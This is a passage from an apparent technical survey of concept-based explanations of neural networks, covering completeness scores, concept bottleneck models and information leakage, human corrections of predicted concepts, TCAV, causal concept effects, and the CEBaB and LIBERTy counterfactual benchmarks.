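There is a mathematical reason for this. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered a layer with d activations and a classifier that computes a weighted sum of them, with weights w. They proved that if someone chooses k directions at random and uses only the scores for those directions, the best copy of the classifier has an expected squared error of at most

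λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d.

Here λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With d random directions, the scores give d independent equations in d unknowns, so we can solve for the activations and recover everything the classifier used. The result does not apply exactly to Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, because they set low concept scores to zero, which loses some information.

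More recently, Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, compared classifiers trained on CLIP's similarity scores for random dictionary phrases, on its scores for phrases a language model wrote for the task, and directly on CLIP's activations. If we treat the last classifier as the network to explain, we can convert the others' accuracies into completeness scores.

| Image collection | Classes | Phrases | Score for random phrases | Score for chosen phrases |
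|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 400 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 400 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

On three of the four collections, a score above 0.9 for the chosen phrases therefore provides little evidence that their meanings matter. The bird collection is the exception, with a gap of 0.18. A completeness score is easier to interpret alongside the score for the same number of random concepts.

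Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a vocabulary scores highly but its concepts make no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain. The results with random phrases suggest that the vocabulary may simply have enough directions to preserve most of the activations, whatever those directions mean. For example, a photograph of a sparrow has some similarity score for "teapot", and that score can help identify the sparrow even though there is no teapot in the picture. Information in a concept's score beyond the concept's true value is called leakage.

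### From reconstruction to completeness

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 compares concepts with the network's own outputs instead of the true labels. An encoder E computes concept representations from the activations, and a decoder D tries to recover the activations from them. The framework then defines three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations h(x) and the recovered ones, D(E(h(x))).
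- The fidelity error is the distance between the network's output f(x) and the output it gives for the recovered activations, g(D(E(h(x)))).
- The model completeness error is the smallest distance from f(x) that any function of the concept representations can achieve.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and then applying g is one possible function of the concept representations, and the best function can't do worse. The second assumes there is a number L such that changing the activations by some distance never changes g's output by more than L times that distance, so small errors in the recovered activations can cause only limited errors in the output.

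We can check this on the patch network by treating the sum of its two activations as the output. Suppose the encoder keeps only whether the patch is red. The best decoder returns the average activations for each colour, (0.7, 0.65) for red and (0.15, 0.25) for blue. The reconstruction error is 0.184. The decoded sums are 1.35 for red and 0.4 for blue, whereas the true sums are 1.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the fidelity error is 0.127. No other function of "red or not" predicts the true sums better, so the completeness error is also 0.127. For a sum of two activations, L is √2, so the upper bound is 0.260.

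The bound does not cover the final "stop" or "go", because the output jumps when the sum passes 1 and no finite L can limit a jump. Yeh and colleagues similarly warn that recovering the activations almost perfectly need not give accurate predictions, since later layers can greatly magnify small differences. Good reconstruction can guarantee completeness, but it isn't necessary, since "red or not" predicts every "stop" and "go" even though it recovers the activations only roughly.

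Kůr and colleagues measured these errors in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five methods of finding concepts. When they split the network just before its final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper bound, because most of the reconstruction error was in directions that had little effect on the output. They also trained new, flexible functions to predict the outputs from the concepts. These reduced the error only slightly, by at most about 9 per cent compared with the original decoder and second half, although a better function might exist that they did not find.

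The framework does not solve the problem of surplus detail. Surplus detail improves reconstruction, because a decoder can recover the patch network's activations perfectly from "exact shade" but not from "red or not". The errors are also averages over a collection of inputs, so on data set B an encoder that reports whether the patch is an octagon has the same errors as one that reports whether it is red. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

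### Attributions that sum to the output

"Completeness" can also describe attributions, which give each concept a number for its contribution to the output on a particular input. The attributions are complete if these numbers, added to a baseline value, equal the output. ConceptSHAP instead divides a score for a whole collection of inputs among the concepts.

Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to calculate each concept's contribution. Insertion adds one concept to the baseline, occlusion removes one from the full set, and both measure the change in the output. Gradient-times-input multiplies a concept's value by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that value. If the decoded output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, all three methods give the same contributions, and these add up exactly to the decoded output. Any difference between the decoded output and the network's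 real output is the fidelity error.

A set of concepts can be complete even when their attributions don't add up to the network's output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if two concepts are both present and 0 otherwise, so the concepts determine every output. When both are present, the output is 1. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because neither has any effect alone, and the total is 0. Occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, because removing either changes the output to 0, and the total is 2.

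Contributions can also add up to the difference between the output and the baseline without explaining anything. We could always assign the whole difference to one concept and zero to the others.

In the ResNet-50 experiments, the contributions added up to the decoded output, apart from rounding errors, for the four methods whose decoders compute weighted sums. For the method with a more complex decoder, increasing the number of concepts from 5 to 50 reduced the fidelity error but barely changed the error of the insertion attributions.

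## Does forcing a network to decide through named concepts make them adequate?

A completeness score can be high even though the network ignores the concepts. Someone who can train a new network can try to prevent this by building a concept bottleneck model, which computes its output only from its predictions of named concepts. But the output may still depend on something other than the concepts, because the predictions can carry extra information about the input, a problem called leakage.

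### How the model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, although earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had also predicted attributes first. They take an ordinary network and resize one layer so that it has one activation for each concept. The part before this layer is the concept encoder, h in the earlier notation, which turns an input x into predicted concept values ĉ = h(x). The part after it is the label predictor g, which computes the output g(ĉ) and never receives the picture itself.

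They tried the design on two tasks. In the first, a network graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. In the second, it identified 200 species of bird in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Training requires the true concept values for every picture, but the finished network needs only the picture.

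The two parts can learn in three ways:

- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values, and the encoder separately learns to predict those values.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error). If λ is small, the encoder can give up some accuracy on the concepts to improve the label.

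| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays and between two and seven percentage points on the birds.

People can also correct the predicted concepts while using the network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, she can set its value to 0, and the label predictor then computes a new grade. People can use the same operation to ask "what if" questions about the decision, such as whether the network would still have predicted severe arthritis without the bone spur. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the predicted concept inside the network, not the knee. Swelling might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it, and correcting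 its value could still make the grade more accurate. The predicted value is the right thing to change when explaining the output, because the output depends on it whatever causes arthritis.

### What the design assumes

The bottleneck costs no accuracy only if the concepts capture everything in the picture that bears on the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this assumption as

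I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

Here Y is the true label, X is the input, and C is the set of true concept values. The mutual information I(Y; X | C) is the number of bits that someone who already knows C would learn about Y by also seeing X. For example, it is 0 if a list of a bird's attributes identifies the species as well as the list and the photograph together.

The assumption concerns only pictures, concepts and labels, so it can be true or false before anyone has trained a network. Suppose again that people meant "stop" to be the label for octagons. "Octagon or not" then satisfies the assumption exactly, and a bottleneck model with that one concept could label every patch correctly. But the original patch network still responds to colour, and we learn nothing about it from the new model. Koh and colleagues found a similar difference between their ordinary bird network and their bottleneck models.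 Simple probes on the ordinary network got 9.3 per cent of the concept values wrong, whereas the encoders in the bottleneck models got 3.1 to 3.4 per cent wrong. Yet the ordinary network was better at identifying species, so it may have done so in a different way.

The bottleneck also doesn't choose the right level of detail. Surplus concepts never make the condition fail, but concepts that are too specific can fail to describe new inputs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) drew cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, and fixed the rule that connects body parts to type. Under this rule, pointy feet count towards being a Glorp. One vocabulary contained the concept "pointy or flat feet". Another replaced it with the six specific foot types in the training pictures. The test pictures contained ten types, so for 40 per cent of the test robots all six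 concepts were false and could not show whether the feet were pointy.

Even after the experimenters had corrected every concept, the network that used specific foot types was right about 77 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92 per cent of the others. The network that used "pointy or flat" was right about 91 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 93 per cent of the others. The specific concepts have the same fault as "scarlet or not", which groups crimson with the blues.

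### How a score can carry extra information

A concept's true value may be yes or no, but most encoders produce a confidence score between 0 and 1. The label predictor can use small differences in score that a person would ignore.

Imagine a bottleneck model that has the single concept "red or not" and must label scarlet and sky "light" and crimson and navy "dark". Knowing whether a patch is red doesn't help, since each label covers one red and one blue. But suppose the encoder is less confident about the dark shades.

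| Shade | Red? | Score for "red" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | yes | 0.99 | light |
| crimson | yes | 0.90 | dark |
| navy | no | 0.10 | dark |
| sky | no | 0.01 | light |

Every score rounds to the right answer about redness. The label predictor can also get every label right, by answering "light" whenever the score is within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If someone asks why crimson got "dark", the only answer available from the network's one concept is "because it is red". That doesn't explain the label, because scarlet is also red and gets "light".

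Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ the network's representation of it. Task leakage is extra information about the label:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Inter-concept leakage is extra information about another concept j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the example, the true value of "red" carries 0 bits of information about the label, while the score for "red" carries 1 bit, which is all the information the label contains. If "light or not" were also in the vocabulary, the score for "red" would also carry 1 bit about that concept.

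Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced the effect with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help with the task. A label predictor that used the concept scores was still right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They trained the encoder before the label predictor, so its training did not reward it for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But the score for "is a 4" varies with how closely a digit resembles a 4, which reveals a good deal about the digit's shape.

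Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary omits a concept that the label depends on. In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. They measured the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher output than a random "no" case, counting ties as half. The best possible result using only the true values of the two concepts is 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have encoded the third number.

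Separate training does not solve the problem, as the digit example shows. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no helps more. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and rounding lowered accuracy from a high level to about 50 per cent, as it should have. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture much of the variation among digits, so rounding does not guarantee that the concepts mean anything.

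Some recent models barely have a bottleneck, because their encoder and label predictor both compute only weighted sums. Enough concepts then preserve what the label predictor needs, whatever they mean, as with the random phrases in the work on completeness. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained over 85 per cent accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object with random strings of letters as the concepts, and again with terms from Roman law. They propose adding a nonlinear step to the encoder, so that the two parts no longer merge into a single weighted sum. This cannot fully prevent leakage, because the encoder in the digit experiment had nonlinear steps too.

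### Side channels

Other designers let the extra information in deliberately. In a hybrid model, the label predictor g receives the concept scores ĉ and additional activations z that have no assigned meaning, and its output is g(ĉ, z). This second route from input to output is called a side channel. A concept embedding model has a less visible side channel. It represents each concept by a list of numbers and passes the whole list to the label predictor, but the user sees only a single score for each concept.

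Koh and colleagues had already objected that a side channel prevents anyone from intervening on one concept alone. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concepts, the side channel may still encode it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns how the concept scores and the side channel's activations vary together. When someone corrects a concept, the network adjusts those activations to match. If a score has variance v and its covariance with an activation is k, raising the score by d changes the activation's expected value by (k/v)d. Corrections then affect more of the calculation, but the side channel's activations still have no names to use in an explanation.

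A side channel can also make leakage scores misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four kinds of bottleneck model on the robots, using the vocabulary with the six foot types. One was an energy-based model, which learns pictures, concepts and labels together.

| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
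| concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
| probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

The energy-based model had almost no measurable leakage, but only because it predicts the label directly from its encoding of the picture. Until someone makes a correction, its concept predictions don't affect the output, so training doesn't push them to carry extra information about it. The leakage figures come from a single training run, but the reason for the low score is the model's design, which is the same in every run. Leakage measures only whether the concept predictions carry extra information, so we also have to check that the network uses them.

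### Where does the accuracy on birds come from?

CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models of images, and widely used models identify more than 70 per cent of its birds. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this accuracy the concepts could account for. They trained classifiers only on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5 per cent. This figure is a rough reference point, not a ceiling, because annotators make mistakes and yes-or-no records lose detail that an encoder could legitimately use.

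Part of the difference comes from how researchers prepare the concept labels. Koh and colleagues replaced each photograph's annotations with the majority vote for its species. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even one whose wings are out of sight. The cleaned labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. They give each species a fixed profile, so the assumption I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 holds by construction. But a network can get every concept right by recognising the species and predicting the concepts in its profile. It would then predict a curved beak because it had recognised the species, which is the reverse of the usual explanation.

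Saralajew and colleagues tested for this by restricting how much of the picture the encoder could use for each concept score. One version could use most or all of the picture, while the others used a single small square per score. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the species from the concept scores.

| What each concept score can draw on | Species identified from the scores | Concept values predicted correctly |
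|---|---|---|
| most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| a square 33 pixels wide | 43% | 90.4% |
| a square 17 pixels wide | 32% | 84.0% |
| a square 9 pixels wide | 16% | 75–77% |

Much of the species information in the scores therefore seems to have come from outside the relevant part of the bird. The comparison is imperfect because the versions used different kinds of network and a small square also cuts off real evidence for shapes and patterns, which probably explains some of the decline in the last column. Joint training had a clearer effect, making the scores more useful for identifying species but less accurate about the bird's attributes. With 33-pixel squares, it raised the share of species identified from 43 to 55 per cent while lowering concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

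Small squares also make it possible to see which part of the picture produced each score. When the encoder had learned from the cleaned labels, 80 per cent of its scores for head concepts came from near the head, but only 18 per cent of its scores for body concepts came from near the body. Its scores for bodies, wings and tails came mostly from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs changed these figures to 59 and 46 per cent.

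The concept embedding model failed differently. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, so the output was responding to parts of the picture in a way that a user watching the concept scores would have missed.

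### What happens when people correct the concepts?

If a network uses its concepts as people do, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones should improve its accuracy. For the robots, it often did. With the well-chosen vocabulary, this correction raised the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a network with no bottleneck.

The benefit disappeared when software supplied the concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues kept the vocabulary with six foot types but used CLIP, the network that matches pictures with phrases, to label the training pictures. Correcting concepts now lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points on the robots concerned. CLIP may apply the words differently from people, so to test whether this explained the drop, they replaced each concept score with the trained network's own answer, rounded to yes or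 no. This kept the network's description of the robot the same, but accuracy still fell by 11.3 points. With accurate labels for the same concepts, the rounding had no effect. So most of the damage came from erasing information in the exact scores.

The same thing happens in the example with a single concept. Crimson scores 0.90 for "red", and the network correctly answers "dark". If someone confirms that the patch is red by setting the score to 1, the answer changes to "light".

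The effect was also large on real photographs. For 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human annotations from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered that of a model with automatic labels from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent. These figures come from one training run each. Even so, the model that was far more accurate before the corrections was the one whose concepts did not match their names.

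### Is some leakage benign?

Critics conclude that leakage defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that the label predictor relies on leaked information rather than on the concepts, which undermines the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of correcting them.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this ideal is impractical. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list every concept that will matter. A network recognising reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get the missing information some other way or make avoidable mistakes. With only 22 of the CUB concepts, an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 extra activations identified 73.3 per cent.

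Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with extra activations Z, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The extra activations contain whatever the picture reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What concept i adds about the label is in the score that a correction changes, and the side channel does not duplicate it.

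The training procedure encourages both by setting all the concepts to their true values and penalising the network if it still gets the label wrong. Large hybrid models that had barely responded to corrections became responsive after this training. So the critics' claim is too strong if they mean that leakage always makes corrections useless.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves a limit to this defence. Localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency as closely as we like, while corrections increase the expected error by any amount. This can happen because a correction changes the concept but not the side channel. Suppose a network always gets "red" wrong in dim pictures, but its side channel registers the dimness and its label predictor has learned to reverse "red" when the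 picture is dim. Its outputs are all correct. If someone corrects "red" in a dim picture, the label predictor reverses the corrected value and gives the wrong answer.

In practice, people will correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced this to 51.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The increases were usually small. The worst increase in each order averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm done by correcting all the concepts in models without either kind of special training. The added penalty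 reduced this average to 0.0004.

### Does a leaky model's vocabulary explain its decisions?

Useful corrections and high accuracy are good reasons to build a network in a certain way, but they do not settle whether its concepts explain what it does. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the critics' complaint is ill-defined, because they have no agreed measure of interpretability and the usual substitutes do not favour strict models. The hybrid model predicted its 22 concepts about as well as the strict one. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor belonged to the same concepts as in the strict model, compared with only 4.45 between two training runs of the strict model.

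The comparison of weights is good evidence that the hybrid model uses its concepts in a similar way. It is weaker evidence about what else the model uses, because 500 activations with small weights can together outweigh five with large ones. Similar use of the concepts also doesn't explain the additional 25.7 percentage points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga infers that the hybrid model probably leaks, because after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model was with every concept correct.

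Woodward's conditional irrelevance makes the complaint testable. The concepts fully account for the output only if, once they are fixed, changing the rest of the picture or the extra activations doesn't change the output. A bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values meets this condition by design, but a hybrid model violates it whenever its side channel affects the output.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but says the same is true of a strict model with an incomplete vocabulary. This seems to confuse the correct label with the model's output. Although a strict model with 22 concepts will often predict the wrong species, anyone who has the 22 values and the label predictor's weights can work out which species it will predict and which changes to the values would alter that prediction. The vocabulary is therefore large enough to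 explain the decision, even though it is too small to identify the bird. Formally, I(Ŷ; X | Ĉ) = 0 however large I(Y; X | C) may be, where Ŷ is the network's output and Ĉ the yes-or-no values it passes on.

That is an advantage for the strict model, though it may not justify the loss of accuracy. A network that misidentifies more than half the birds has few uses, however well we can explain it. Espinosa Zarlenga is also right that partial explanations have value. Suppose a network outputs "stop" only for red octagons, and has a concept for colour and a side channel for shape. "It output 'stop' because the patch was red" is true, since the network would have output "go" for a blue octagon. In Woodward's terms, the explanation's fault is that it omits shape. But a user who sees only the concept scores cannot tell how much the explanation omits, or whether the omitted part decided this particular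 case.

Saralajew and colleagues, who agree that some leakage may be benign, therefore recommend reporting how accurately a simple classifier can identify the species from the concept scores alone. For the concept embedding model trained on individual annotations, this classifier was 52.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.5 per cent for the model itself. The 15-point gap indicates that the scores leave out a good deal, but because it is an average, users can't tell from it which decisions are affected.

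Even the strictest bottleneck guarantees only that the output depends on the values in the concept layer. If the value for "curved beak" actually responds to the colour of the head, then "because the beak was curved" is a false explanation, and you can't detect this from the rounding or the absence of a side channel. To find out, someone has to change only the beak in the picture and see whether the value changes.

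## How can one test whether a decision depends on a concept?

The direct test is to change only that concept in the input and see whether the network's decision changes. This is hard with photographs and harder with text, so researchers have often looked for the concept in the network's activations instead.

### Concept activation vectors

A probe estimates a concept from the activations and takes no account of what the later layers do with them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further with TCAV. To find out how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.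 They then calculate how quickly the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move in that direction:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v.

Here ∇g lists how sensitive the "zebra" score is to each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Because any set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the fitting 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

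Unlike a probe, TCAV involves the second half of the network. But the direction it uses to represent a concept may instead reflect something that accompanies the concept. Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the executives wore suits.

This can go wrong in the patch network. Suppose someone uses data set B to make a direction for "octagon". All the octagons in that set are red, so the classifier separates red from blue. The direction from the average blue activations, (0.15, 0.25), to the average red ones, (0.7, 0.65), is (0.81, 0.59) when scaled to length 1. Moving one unit in that direction raises the network's sum by 1.40 for every patch. "Octagon" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1 for "stop", even though the network ignores shape. In data set A, octagons and circles produce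 the same activations, so no direction separates them.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, found the same error in a network trained to classify bars as horizontal or vertical. Ninety per cent of the horizontal bars were red, and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar, but colour still got a TCAV score of 1.0.

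### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring the effect of the change itself. For a concept C with the values 0 and 1, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over inputs. Abraham and colleagues use a version for a single input, which compares the input with a copy in which only C has changed, from c to c′:

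ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x with C = c′) − f(x).

For the patch network, we can count "stop" as 1 and "go" as 0. Painting a scarlet octagon navy has an effect of 0 − 1 = −1. Turning the same scarlet octagon into a scarlet circle has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. The table compares the average effects with the differences we would observe without changing the patches, calculated as the share of "stop" among patches with the property minus the share among those without it.

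| Concept | Observed difference, data set A | Observed difference, data set B | Causal concept effect in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| red or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| octagon or not | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To find the effect of shape in data set B, we have to make red circles and blue octagons, which it does not contain. ("Scarlet or not" has no single effect, because interventions on it are ambiguous.)

Measuring a concept's effect in a single case avoids the problem that effects can cancel out when averaged across cases. If a network outputs "stop" for red octagons and blue circles and "go" for the rest, the average effect of shape is 0, but the effect in each case is 1 or −1.

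The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to do this, but they warn that a generator can learn the correlations they wanted to remove. If most of its training pictures of bicycles also contain cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

When the input is text, people can edit it to change one concept at a time. To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, with each edit changing only what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter. One edit makes the lobster terrible, and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. Five other people checked each of the 15,089 texts in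 the resulting collection, and in 99 per cent of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

Abraham and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to predict the star ratings and measured how the edits changed both its predictions and the ratings that people gave.

| Change from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's rating (stars) | Effect on people's ratings (stars) |
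|---|---|---|
| food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The order is the same in both columns, but BERT responded more strongly than people to service and ambiance. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the first column, even where the second would be more sensible.

### Counterfactuals from a causal model

A person who edits a review has to guess what the reviewer would have written if the food had been worse. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guess by inventing the process that produces the texts. They write down a causal model, in which an equation sets each concept from its causes and some random noise, and the language model GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text. There are three data sets:

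- In the first, a nurse talks to the personnel department, and the task is to predict whether the nurse will experience no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. Gender, age and race affect the nurse's licence, department and seniority, and most of these affect the risk directly.
- In the second, an applicant writes a personal statement, and the task is to rate the applicant. Gender, race and age affect education, which affects work experience, certificates, volunteering and income. The rating depends on education, experience, certificates and volunteering.
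- In the third, a patient describes symptoms in a forum post, and the task is to tell migraine, sinusitis and influenza apart. Here the label comes first and causes the symptoms.

In the equations for job applicants, changing gender can also change education. The model assigns a number to each race, age and gender group. Education equals 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). For a White woman aged 33 to 44, race is 2, age is 1 and gender is 0. If the noise is 0.2, her education is 1.4, which rounds to 1 (a bachelor's degree). If we change gender to 1 (male) and keep the noise the same, education becomes 1.8, which rounds to 2 (a master's degree).

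The change in education also affects whether the applicant has a certificate, which depends on 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise. With experience at 1 and noise of 0.1, this value rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so the applicant now has a certificate. The rating depends on 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise. With no volunteering and noise of 0.4, the added education and the certificate raise the rating from 1.0 to 1.6, which changes the applicant from a "potential hire" to a "recommended" one.

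GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values. Toker and colleagues keep the same persona, which supplies details such as the applicant's motivation, and the same template, which supplies the structure. They also switch off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words. Comparing the explained model's outputs on the original and new texts, which are about 300 words long, gives the single-case effect. The three data sets contain about 3,200 such pairs of texts.

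The pairs still differ in unintended ways. In one example, a male nurse in psychiatry becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The change of department follows from the equations, but the second text also omits the name James and a remark about having first trained for a higher licence. If a network responds to names, the measured effect includes that response. People who checked the texts found 94 per cent of the intended concept values, but only 85 per cent in the job applications.

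### Two ways to score an explanation

An explanation method predicts how the model's output probabilities will change when a concept changes. Error distance measures how far the prediction is from the true effect. Toker and colleagues average three distances. One compares only the directions of the predicted and true effects, one compares only their sizes, and one compares both.

Order-faithfulness asks only whether the method puts the effects of two changes in the right order. For each class, it checks whether the sign of

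(true effect of change 1) − (true effect of change 2)

matches the sign of the same difference between the predicted effects. The score is the share of matches. Suppose a method predicts that painting a scarlet octagon navy lowers the probability of "stop" by 0.5 and that making it a circle lowers it by 0.1. The true figures are 1 and 0. Both predictions are wrong, but the order is right, so order-faithfulness is 1. This makes it possible to assess methods that only give importance scores on a scale of their own.

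Toker and colleagues tested several families of methods on five models. Rewriting methods use another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text to change the concept's value. Matching methods look for three existing texts that have the new value and otherwise resemble the original, and they differ in how they measure resemblance. An erasure method called LEACE removes a concept from the activations. Toker and colleagues could apply it only to symptoms, because a symptom can be absent.

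| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| matching with an untrained-for-the-task network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
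| erasure (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Guessing would get about half the orders right if there were no ties, so the last two methods did no better than guessing. The best method may lead partly because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and one of the explained models is also a DeBERTa trained to predict the label. The method's error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next best method had 0.52. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, rewriting had the lowest error, 0.43.

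The methods were also tested on whether they could rank concepts by their overall importance to a model. The best matching method put 78 to 88 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the data set, while ConceptSHAP ordered only 33 to 45 per cent correctly. A concept's share of a completeness score was therefore a worse guide to its effect than a random ranking, which would order about half the pairs correctly.

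### Total and direct effects

Toker and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewriting was the best method on CEBaB. They suggest that it did well there because language models edit reviews much as people do, and badly on LIBERTy because it does not follow the process that generated the texts. But the difference also depends on which effect we want to measure.

The total effect of a concept includes its effects through other concepts that it changes, while the direct effect excludes them. Suppose the patches in data set B come from a factory that cuts the shapes first and then paints the octagons red and the circles blue. Cutting an octagon instead of a circle would change the colour and therefore the output, so the total effect of shape is 1. The effect of 0 in the earlier table is the direct effect, because we changed the shape and kept the colour the same.

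LIBERTy measures total effects. In its model of job applicants, gender affects the rating only through education and what follows from it. A network that ignored every word about gender would still show an effect of gender, because changing the applicant's gender also changes their degree. An instruction to Gemini to change the applicant's gender doesn't specify that the degree should change too. If Gemini leaves the degree alone, the resulting estimate of the total effect will be wrong, but it may be right for the direct effect. Someone investigating whether a network discriminates by gender would usually want to know both effects, and would be misled by mistaking the total effect for the direct one.

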